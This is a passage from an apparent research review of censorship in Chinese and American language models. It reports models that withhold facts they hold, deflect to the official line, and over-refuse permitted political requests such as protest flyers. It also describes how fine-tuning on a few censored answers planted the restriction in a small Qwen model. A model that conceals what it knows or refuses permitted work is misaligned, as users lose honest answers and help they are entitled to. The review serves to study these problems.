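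The sixth prediction therefore holds for Qwen in that refusals became less common but answers did not become franker. But the official line seems to have spread well beyond the questions that earlier models refused. The evidence for this spread is stronger than the evidence that refusals declined, since the decline was uneven in both studies.

The prediction remains untested for other developers because nobody has tracked their models in the same way. The mix of responses seems to vary by developer. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts and found that DeepSeek refused most often, while Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen gave longer answers that followed the official line. The results were almost identical in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese.

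That last finding conflicts with the image study, in which models gave the official line in 16.0% of answers in Chinese and 5.9% in English. The results may differ because the image study used models with published weights, whereas a company's own chatbot may have filters or hidden instructions that apply in every language.

### How far this resembles flooding

Some models praise China and change the subject, as the government's commentators do on social media. When the China Media Project, a research group, asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation, the model's answer covered only achievements such as renewable energy and poverty reduction, although Pew Research Center surveys find that views of China around the world are broadly negative. The project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) connects this answer with "information guidance", a Chinese propaganda policy that includes drowning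 out unwanted facts with preferred content.

Changing the subject is even easier to see in CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries, and analysed Taiwan separately. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with a sentence about Australia and then praised China's commitment to peaceful development under the Communist Party. An AI judge flagged 551 answers in which material about China replaced much of the requested content. About 68% of these barely discussed the country the user had asked about.

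On the ten most affected topics, the average rate of such answers was 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | about 14% | about 14% |

GLM's rise suggests that the frankness of some Zhipu models in English does not carry over to Chinese. Qwen's low rate is compatible with its high scores in Frank's test, because a model can follow the official line about China without bringing China into answers about other countries. CEIAS asked each question once in each language and tested no models from outside China, so the rates are rough.

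The resemblance to flooding is only partial. Models sometimes argue with critics, which the commentators King and colleagues studied almost never did. Qwen's chatbot, for example, dismissed reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation". The commentators also posted in bursts, whereas a model produces approved material only when someone asks a question.

The more important difference is that a flood of cheerful posts makes a critical post harder to find but doesn't remove it, while a chatbot usually gives one answer, with nothing beside it to show the user what is missing. A chatbot can also crowd out a subject in one paragraph, without the many posts a platform requires. The official line in a chatbot is therefore more like a rewritten encyclopedia entry than a flood of posts.

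The state's purpose is also less clear with models than with the commentators, who worked on assignment. It is hard to see why any official would want a model to answer a question about Australian foreign policy with a speech about China. An overcautious developer could produce such answers without an order to distract anyone.

### Whether caps on refusal are the cause

Chinese standards give developers a motive to replace refusals with approved answers. The standards cap refusals of permitted questions at 5% and separately test the content of answers, and an answer that gives the official line can meet both requirements.

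*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) gives some evidence that Chinese models comply in this way. On plain queries, Chinese models followed the content rules 97% of the time and refused 80% of the time, while other models did each about 89% of the time. If the two figures cover the same queries, at least 17% of the Chinese models' replies followed the rules without refusing. When the researchers added instructions to adopt a dangerous persona, the Chinese models refused 98% of the time, so they still refused openly hostile requests.

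The caps do not explain the timing of refusals well, however. The refusal tests date from February 2024, before any of the Qwen models in either study, so neither study has an earlier model for comparison. In Frank's series, refusals then rose to a peak in April 2025. They were zero in the models released after November 2025, when the replacement standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China took effect. But that standard had moved the caps to an appendix for reference, so refusals were lowest when the caps were formally weakest.

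The caps also cover only refusals of permitted questions, and a hostile prompt about Tiananmen would more plausibly count as forbidden. A model should refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions, so a developer who trained only for the tests would have taught Qwen3.5 to refuse Frank's Chinese prompts rather than answer them. The caps could still have had an indirect effect if training a model to refuse fewer harmless questions also made it less likely to refuse sensitive ones.

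Commercial pressure could have had the same effect, since customers dislike a model that keeps refusing. Neither explanation accounts for GLM-4, which was subject to the same standards and market but mostly answered Frank's questions accurately.

The caps are therefore consistent with the shift in Qwen, but there is little evidence that they caused it. The rule about the content of answers is a more likely reason that the answers follow the official line, because it applies to every answer, however often a model refuses. Researchers could test the effect of the caps by comparing models from before and after February 2024 on permitted and forbidden questions. If the caps caused the shift, refusals should have decreased mainly on the permitted questions.

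## What a model knows but does not say

King, Pan and Roberts could study deletion because their software copied posts before censors could delete them. When a chatbot refuses to describe a protest, researchers have no such copy, and they cannot tell from the refusal alone whether a filter stopped an answer or whether the model knew anything about the protest.

Researchers have found partial substitutes. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a reader can compare the two. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the company's filter. A model that omits a fact from one reply sometimes includes it in another, which shows that the model had the information.

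### Answers that arrive and then vanish

Some filters act only after the answer has left the company's server. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested five chatbots for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). They asked each one 80 potentially sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and repeated all 240 versions five times. They recorded both what appeared on the screen and what the server sent to the browser.

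When a user asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a "content security warning". Interrupted answers from Qwen and DeepSeek were on average nearly as long as their normal ones. Baidu's server sent whole answers, but the page displayed only a fragment of them.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Where it blocked most often |
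|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 186 | The answer |
| Kimi | 117 | The answer |
| DeepSeek | 88 | The answer |
| Qwen | 62 | The question |
| Doubao | 14 | The question |

Filters on questions usually blocked the same question all five times, but filters on answers were less consistent. When a service blocked the answer to a question at least once, it blocked all five answers less than a tenth of the time. This is probably because a model words its answer differently each time, and only some versions contain what triggers the filter. A researcher who asks each question once will miss many of these blocks.

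Ablove and colleagues found that Doubao's filter blocked the least, yet Doubao refused more requests about China than any other model in the 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks, and Doubao may have changed in the more than a year between them. But Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks by filters, and a company that trains its model to refuse has less need of a filter, so ranking companies by their filters alone could be badly misleading.

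AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) reports that text was still disappearing in late 2026. Researchers asked nine models about feminism in China on 17 November and twice saw text appear and then vanish. They had saved DeepSeek's reasoning a few seconds after asking it, in Spanish, whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. By then, the model had opened five web pages, including reports of platforms closing accounts for "inciting gender antagonism".

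### Reasoning that the answer leaves out

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) systematically compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its answers. They took 646 topics, each with at least one suppressed article, from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's own API to ask the model, in Chinese, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China.

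Qiu and colleagues got neither reasoning nor an answer for 12 topics (1.9%). Four of these requests returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" and the other eight returned a blank reply. For another 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. They call this "semantic divergence", and most such replies would count as deflections. They found neither pattern for 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

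Twenty topics are too few for a firm comparison. If R1 deflected on 11% of all topics, whatever their subject, there would still be about a one in ten chance that it deflected on none of the 20. The comparison prompts also left out the words "in China", so they differed in what they referred to as well as in how sensitive they were.

The keyword test is also rough. It counts an answer as a deflection if it discusses an event under another name, but misses an answer that names the event and gives the official line. The 11.1% is therefore not an estimate of all the censorship in R1's answers.

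R1 deflected more often on particular events than on general themes, and most often on the legal system, politics and history. Qiu and colleagues say that the deflected topics mostly involved criticism of the government and calls for collective action, and that this fits the platform findings. But they did not separate critical topics from mobilising ones, so their results cannot show whether criticism or mobilisation mattered more.

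They also tried to reconstruct what R1 would have said without suppression. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, a related general-purpose model, and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. The word "transparency" often appeared in V3's answers but not in R1's, while "innovation" was more common in R1's.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The word most often missing from R1's answers means "review" or "comment", and others mean "dimension", "objective" and "suggestion". V3 may have assessed the reasoning as if it were a draft. Many of the missing words would then come from V3's assessment, and there would be no reason to expect them in R1's answers.

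### Filter or weights

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied R1 outside DeepSeek's chat service to find out where the company's restrictions are. The researchers collected 10,030 English questions, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 gave the official line on 97% of the questions and refused to answer the rest. It left its reasoning blank for all of them.

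The researchers had kept only questions that R1 censored, so they needed new ones to measure how common the censorship was. They generated 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects, which DeepSeek's filter cannot explain.

Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, got reasoning about the topic in all but 12 cases. They suggest that Naseh and colleagues had tested smaller "distilled" models, which learn from a larger model's answers, and that these had stricter moderation. But the distilled models turned out to be almost uncensored, so this explanation is mistaken. The results may differ because a request for comment triggers the restriction less often than a pointed question, or because DeepSeek's interface used different settings. Putting the same questions to R1 both ways would help explain the difference.

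| Model | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, because of how the researchers chose them |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% |
| Six models distilled from R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |

The distilled models could easily have learned the restriction. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, a small Qwen model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, but the model also began to censor other sensitive subjects and skipped its reasoning more often on ordinary science questions. A developer who wanted to restrict one subject could therefore restrict others by accident.

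With Alibaba's QwQ-32B, by contrast, most of the restrictions appear to have been in the service rather than the model. A copy run privately openly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, while the same model on Alibaba's website was much stricter, though Naseh and colleagues give no rate for the website. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot make this comparison when a company keeps its weights private.

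Copies of a model can also behave differently even when the restrictions are in the weights. In the audit described earlier, the answers from Amazon's copy of R1 did not stand out from those of Western models. Amazon may have run R1 with different settings, or the audit's questions may have been milder.

Evidence from inside the models supports the view that some of the restriction is in the weights. Frank's probes detected sensitive subjects in the models' internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports an internal feature linked to Chinese government positions in both R1 and Qwen3. The researchers found it by comparing models, without specifying in advance what to look for.

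### Finding refused subjects without a list

Most of these studies began with subjects already known to be sensitive, so they could not discover unexpected restrictions. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that gets a model to name subjects it avoids and uses each one to search for more. The program then tests each subject with separate requests and keeps it if the model refuses at least half of them.

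The first test of the program used Tulu 3, a model whose safety training data is public. The program found 30 of the 36 kinds of request that developers had trained Tulu to refuse, according to the paper's results (the abstract gives 31). Asking the model what it would not discuss found 28, so the more elaborate method seemed to add little in this test.

A DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters did not name subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly what was forbidden, but the program found that the model refused requests about Taiwan, protests, human rights and censorship, among others.

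This model appears to be the distilled version of R1 that censored only 0.15% of the questions from Naseh and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because a program that searches for refusals can find them even if they are rare. The program lists subjects to investigate but does not estimate how often a user would meet a refusal. It also does not show whether a developer intended a refusal or the model generalised from something else.

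### Facts that a model can still supply

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that Chinese models contain facts that they don't reveal. The researchers wanted to find ways to get truthful answers from models and to detect false ones. Chinese models offered a more realistic test than the models used in most earlier work, which researchers had trained to lie. Such models may be easier to catch than ones whose falsehoods arose in ordinary development.

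The researchers wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects and chose 90 test questions from those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts that an OpenAI model had given repeatedly and a Google model had checked. For a question about how people in China commemorate the Tiananmen protests, the facts included candles and the Goddess of Democracy, a statue that students put up in the square.

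A smaller Qwen3 model supplied 26% of the facts in ten ordinary attempts at each question. After further training on general examples of honesty, none of them about the sensitive subjects, it supplied 73%. Guesswork might produce a general claim, such as that police arrested protesters, but it could hardly produce so many specific details, so most of the additional facts must have been in the model already.

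Several other methods also drew out more facts, and the best of those that need no retraining worked on larger models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba. None of the methods removed every falsehood. The models may never have learned the facts that were still missing, or they may have learned them but still left them out.

Qwen3 could also recognise many of its own false answers. When the researchers presented its answers as another model's work, it classified them almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) found that the internal activity of several open-weight models can also reveal political falsehoods.

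Gaps in censored training text therefore cannot be the main reason Qwen3 fails on these questions. The result does not extend to every sensitive subject, because Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that the model sometimes answered correctly. A little-known village protest, for example, may be missing from the model's training text.

### What reasoning reveals about causes

A model's reasoning can also show that it has the facts. When Naseh and colleagues asked QwQ to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square, it wrote in its reasoning that protests began in April 1989 and that many people died in the crackdown of 3 and 4 June. It then wrote that it couldn't discuss politically sensitive topics, and refused.

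That last remark is weak evidence of why QwQ refused. Models learn to write reasoning just as they learn to write answers, so the remark may be a phrase that often appears with refusals but doesn't cause them.

Rager and colleagues tested whether blank reasoning causes the DeepSeek model to refuse. In their sample, the reasoning was blank in 96% of refusals but also, judging by their figures, in about two-thirds of other replies. When they forced the model to leave its reasoning blank on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. Blank reasoning made refusal somewhat more likely but rarely caused it on its own.

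Casademunt and colleagues also found that turning reasoning on made little difference to Qwen3's honesty. Reasoning is most useful as a record of facts that the answer omits. To learn what causes a refusal, researchers have to change something and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Why the location matters

A filter applies only to one company's service and can change overnight, while a restriction in the model's weights is present in every copy. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction but acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the two.

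Findings about blocking by a service therefore go out of date faster than findings about a downloadable model. Ablove and colleagues measured blocking rates on five services during one week in March 2025, and all five services had already changed since January. Anyone can still download R1 and repeat the tests that Naseh and colleagues ran on it.

It is hard to be sure that retraining has removed a restriction from a model's weights. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts to remove its censorship. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version and found no refusals on politically sensitive Chinese subjects. When they tested a compressed version, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, it refused to discuss ten groups of these subjects. Perplexity had been running a compressed version in its service and fixed the problem by April 2025.

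Removing refusals may also leave the official line in place. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found that community versions of models, altered to stop refusing, still had a bias about Taiwan that depended on whether the user wrote in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan or the Simplified characters used on the mainland. The paper also cites a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty in which Kimi K3 passed all ten first-stage questions in Traditional characters but only one in Simplified. Testing the model only in Traditional characters would not have revealed this bias.

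### New events

The seventh prediction was that companies would handle new sensitive events late unless they updated their filters. No study appears to have tested it. Ablove and colleagues measured blocking during a single week and called for more work on how it changes over time.

The closest evidence concerns the assumption behind the prediction. According to the China Media Project, companies tailor their own services to breaking stories, while downloaded copies lack the Party's guidance on those stories. The service and the copy therefore probably differ, but this does not show that the service starts out more open and becomes stricter.

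For some events there may be no delay. DeepSeek's service regularly blocked its own answer when asked who leads China, probably because the answer contained Xi Jinping's name. A filter like this would block an answer about a new scandal involving Xi within the first hour, without any update. But Weibo's censors had no reason to look for "37 people" until the Beijing rainstorm made the phrase sensitive. The prediction is most plausible for events like the rainstorm, which involve no name or phrase that is already sensitive.

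A test that gives the model a news report and asks for a summary would also need to ask direct questions about the report, because a request for a summary may not trigger censorship. Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, although R1 censored its answers to direct questions about similar subjects.

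## How censorship reaches models built in other countries

OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on public text in Chinese as well as English. On the Chinese web, censors have deleted some accounts of events, and state media have supplied others. An American model can therefore repeat the Chinese government's version of an event, even though Chinese regulators have no say in its training and nobody in either country planned this result.

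In 2021, before chatbots were widely used, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, the political scientist who wrote about friction and flooding, studied how censorship affects word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it. For example, if "election" often appeared near "chaos" in the training text, the two words would get similar numbers.

Yang and Roberts compared embeddings from Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, with embeddings from another encyclopedia, Baidu Baike. Baidu Baike's contributors must register under their real names, reviewers check edits before publication, and some pages about leaders and political events must cite state media. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) reports that the two sets of embeddings linked very different adjectives to subjects that the Party censors.

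Each of those sets came from a single source, but a chatbot learns from many, so the slant of one encyclopedia might disappear among the rest.

### State media in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues, again including Roberts, looked for the Chinese state's writing in the text that developers use to train models. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. They compared its pages with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They counted a page as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with a state article that one had probably been copied from the other, or both from a third text.

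About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese pages (1.64%) matched. The rate was close to average for pages about football or the weather, but ranged from 3% to 24% for pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. A developer who excluded all such sites would still collect most of this material, because other websites have copied it.

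Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it counts copies of state articles on any website but counts Wikipedia's articles only on Wikipedia. When the researchers searched for copies of both, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

A match is evidence of shared wording, not agreement, so a blogger who quoted an official speech at length to attack it would also count. But the two collections hold only part of what the state writes or controls, so the true share is probably higher.

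OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, so the researchers tested what their models had memorised. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially distinctive of the state articles, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it could supply the rest. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They completed these at least as often as phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The articles were very probably in the models' training text. The test cannot measure how much of that text came from the state, because the researchers chose phrases that models were likely to memorise.

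### What scripted news does to a model

To test whether propaganda in the training text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on articles in state-controlled media that followed no known script but covered similar topics in the same years, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all the copies the same post-training in English.

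After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted news or ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The researchers also asked the original model, and copies trained on 64,000 examples of each kind of text, whether China was an autocracy. The original model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news called the system a hybrid, and the copy trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

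The comparison with unscripted news is the most useful part of the experiment because it separates the effect of the state's scripts from that of other Chinese reporting on the same events. Ordinary web pages also had some effect, so part of the slant in a real model may come from Chinese text that no official wrote.

The size of the effect is weaker evidence about commercial models. Llama 2 learned the scripted articles last, and models tend to be influenced most by what they learned most recently. It had also seen so little Chinese before that the 6,400 articles made up a far larger share of its Chinese text than they would of GPT-4o's. Waight and colleagues say they do not know how closely their procedure resembles a company's, and claim only that the mechanism is plausible.

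The training also influenced answers in Japanese, Korean and English. The effect was stronger in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, than in Korean. If commercial models work in the same way, their answers should favour the Chinese government more when the user writes in Chinese.

### The same question in Chinese and in English

Waight and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 with nine research assistants. They asked the model each question in both languages and translated the answers so the assistants couldn't tell which language each was originally in. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 53%, about what guessing would produce.

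AI judges compared answers to a larger set of questions, and rated the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Several of the models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Results were similar for questions about Xi or the Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

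These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. An answer could be judged more favourable because of a single warmer adjective, so 84% does not mean that GPT-4o's Chinese answers were propaganda.

The researchers also tested whether people simply write more warmly about their own country in their own language, whatever their government does. They looked at 37 countries that each have at least 70% of the world's speakers of their main language. If national pride were the whole explanation, the models should favour Denmark in Danish about as much as they favour Turkmenistan in Turkmen. Instead, the models favoured a country more in its own language when its press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, the local language made little difference or produced slightly less favourable answers. The pattern held when the researchers compared the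 local languages with Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

Countries without a free press differ from Denmark in other ways. They may have less text online, and many of their critics may live abroad and write in English. The result also cannot separate the effect of what a state publishes from the effect of what it deletes, since governments that control the press usually do both. Waight and colleagues have experimental evidence only about adding state text. Nobody has trained a model on the Chinese web as it would look if censors had deleted nothing, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

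### A rerun on current models

The original audits used models that are now old, but Messing, one of the researchers, later led a rerun on newer ones. *Model Audit*, on the study's companion website, gives results for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions when the question was in Chinese.

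Countries with less press freedom still tended to get more favourable answers in their own language. Messing gives a correlation of −0.89 with press freedom for 38 countries, apparently the original 37 and China. This correlation is very strong, but it describes national averages, so it does not mean that press freedom predicts individual answers nearly as well.

The rerun left out questions that a model had refused in either language, because a refusal usually loses to a real answer, whatever that answer's slant. This is sensible for measuring favourability, but *Cross-National Audit* reports that it removed 34% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and only 2.5% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's results therefore cover only the 66% of questions it answered in both languages.

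Messing also found that newer models had memorised far more state phrases, but this comparison is less reliable. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the new models, unlike the old ones, were told to continue the text without comment, and they could write up to four times as much. The scoring software searched the whole reply for a match, so a longer reply was more likely to contain one. Comparing state phrases with ordinary ones within each model avoids this problem, and the models had again memorised the state phrases at least as well.

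State media can also reach users through web search, even if a developer filters its training text perfectly. The American think tank FDD (2026) notes that many prominent Western news sites charge readers or block AI companies' software, whereas state media are free. Chatbots that search the web therefore often send users to state media.

### Two scripts for one language

Comparing a model's answers in Chinese and English is imperfect because a translated question may not mean quite the same thing. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the mainland's Simplified characters with the Traditional ones used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, since the same sentence can be written in either script without changing a word. If censored text influences a model, its answers in Simplified characters should show more of that influence.

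In one example, ChatGPT described the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, in both Simplified and Traditional Chinese. The Simplified answer mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, while the Traditional answer described camps and accused the Chinese government of genocide.

To find out whether this was typical, the researchers tested seven American models between November 2024 and January 2025. The requests covered 491 neutral nouns and 1,147 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and 500 political prisoners. The researchers repeated each request ten times. They also trained software to distinguish Baidu Baike articles from Chinese Wikipedia articles, and used it to judge whether an answer resembled censored text.

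On the sensitive subjects, answers from GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2 resembled censored text more often in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones. But Llama also showed a significant difference on the neutral nouns, where censorship is an unlikely cause. For the two Claude models, a substantial share of the Traditional answers resembled censored text, but almost none of the Simplified ones did.

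Four models also gave significantly less opinionated answers in Simplified characters, which would fit a web where people avoid expressing political views. Two of the four, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, did the same for neutral nouns.

The models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850 times), the opposite of what the theory predicts. Gemini 1.5 Flash alone accounts for most of the difference. Ahmed and colleagues treated a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias, so this measure could hardly have counted against their claim of bias.

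The evidence of bias from censorship is reasonably good for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models, but the results are too mixed to support the researchers' conclusion that all seven models have it. The study suggests that the effect does not depend only on the user's language. When the researchers asked in English for an answer in Chinese, the differences were generally smaller but did not disappear.

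### Refusing to criticise restrictive governments

Refusals are another kind of influence, alongside favourable answers. The protest flyers and satirical poems mentioned earlier were part of a larger test that the Oversight Board ran in March 2026. The Board sent ten models seven kinds of request about ten jurisdictions, with four targets in each, such as the leader by name or the government as a whole. It made each request five times and got 13,524 responses.

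The five restrictive countries, including China, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The permissive ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or do not enforce them. The Board wrote in English from an address in Australia and turned off the hosting companies' content filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves.

| Request | Refused, restrictive countries | Refused, permissive countries |
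|---|---|---|
| Protest flyer or satirical limerick | 34% | 14% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justification of violence, or satire depicting it | 92% | 94% |

Whether a country was restrictive mattered only for requests for flyers and limericks. The Board estimates that the odds of refusing these were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries, but the estimate is imprecise because it covers only ten jurisdictions (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 27). *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that models refused 45% of these requests for China, above the average for restrictive countries. The other four restrictive countries must have averaged about 31%, so the refusals are not specific to China.

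Comparing requests for protest flyers and limericks helps separate coordination from criticism, because both attack the same target but only a flyer can help people act together. The Board found that models refused flyers more often than limericks for both restrictive and permissive countries. Each made up half of these requests, so the refusal rate for restrictive countries must have been between 34% and 68% for flyers and below 34% for limericks. For permissive countries, it must have been between 14% and 28% for flyers and below 14% for limericks. DeepSeek-R1 was a partial exception, refusing slightly more limericks than flyers about permissive countries. Two models refused neither.

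This agrees with the second prediction, that collective-action potential raises refusal, but it also weakens the link with Chinese censorship. Most of these models are American, and they refused flyers more often than limericks even when the protest was in a democracy. A developer can train a model to be more careful about protests than about jokes without sharing the Chinese government's fear of crowds. A limerick is also obviously not serious, so coordination is not the only difference between the two tasks.

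The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Developer | Refused, restrictive countries | Refused, permissive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
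| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 is cautious about political criticism regardless of the country, while Llama 4 Maverick is cautious only for countries where such criticism is risky. An audit limited to China would not have revealed this difference.

### Why American models refuse

Chinese state media are unlikely to be the main cause of these refusals. The Board wrote in English, where Waight and colleagues expect Chinese text to matter less, and Chinese newspapers have no obvious reason to protect the king of Thailand. Training text also doesn't easily explain the difference between Google's two models, unless Google trained them on very different text, so a difference in post-training seems more likely. The Board also suspects that training text creates weak associations and that post-training has much stronger effects.

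Caution about users' safety explains more. The flyer request mentioned a protest in the country concerned, so it was reasonable to expect that somebody would hand out the flyer there, and in China that person might go to prison. Models also mentioned risk in 57% of the answers advising against protest in restrictive countries, compared with 12% for permissive ones.

The Board warns that people in Brisbane, Australia, who want to protest events in China might get less help from models, even though their protest is legal. That may be true, but the Board did not test it. Asking models for a flyer for a Brisbane protest against the Chinese government would have shown whether they limit help to protect the user or to protect the government.

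A third possibility is that models learn to defer to local law. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it could not violate Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the king, although nothing in the request placed the user under Thai law. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, so how they treat different leaders is better evidence. The next table gives the number of refusals out of five requests for a flyer attacking each leader by name.

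| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
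| King Charles III, Britain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the authorities, yet Gemini and Llama wrote all ten flyers against Erdogan, which neither deference to law nor concern for safety would predict. These explanations also fail to predict refusals about Taiwan, where criticising the president is legal and safe. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of those about the other permissive countries. Perhaps the model treats anything close to the dispute between Taiwan and China as sensitive, whoever the target is.

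There is no evidence that any government asked for these refusals. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that neither the Board nor Waight and colleagues show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies. Meta declined to comment on the findings, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. The gap between Google's two models also makes a company-wide rule protecting particular leaders less likely. Suzor, a Board member, thinks inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects.

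The most likely explanation may combine training text with learned caution. A model could learn from news and human-rights reports that people go to prison for criticising Xi or the Thai king, and learn in post-training to avoid whatever seems dangerous. It would then refuse the flyer even though nobody had written a rule about either man. If so, a government's repression could influence a foreign model even through text that condemns that repression. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why the refusals only roughly match the reputation of a country or leader.

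### What a refusal about China reveals

The Board's results suggest that a model's refusal to criticise Xi is weak evidence that it came from China. Both DeepSeek models refused to write flyers and limericks about restrictive countries at least 25 percentage points more often than about permissive ones, but so did three of the eight American models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick).

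If someone finds a gap of that size in an unidentified model, the odds that the model is Chinese rise by a factor of 8/3, or about 2.7, assuming that Chinese models always show such a gap and American ones do so three times in eight. Someone who started with even odds should now be only about 73% confident. This figure is imprecise because it is based on just ten models, and it concerns restrictive countries in general.

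A larger gap, or one that extends to harmless requests, would be stronger evidence. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested also refused more requests about China, but almost only when the user wanted to organise something, while the Chinese models often refused people who were acting alone.

The content of answers can distinguish developers better than refusals do. All 60 answers that DeepSeek-V3 gave to the Board's opinion questions about China's authorities were favourable, as were 84% of R1's. Only 3% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers and 2% of Grok 4 Fast's were. Just 2% of R1's answers about Turkey were favourable, so DeepSeek's models did not support every restrictive government. Waight and colleagues likewise found R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions, in English as well as Chinese.

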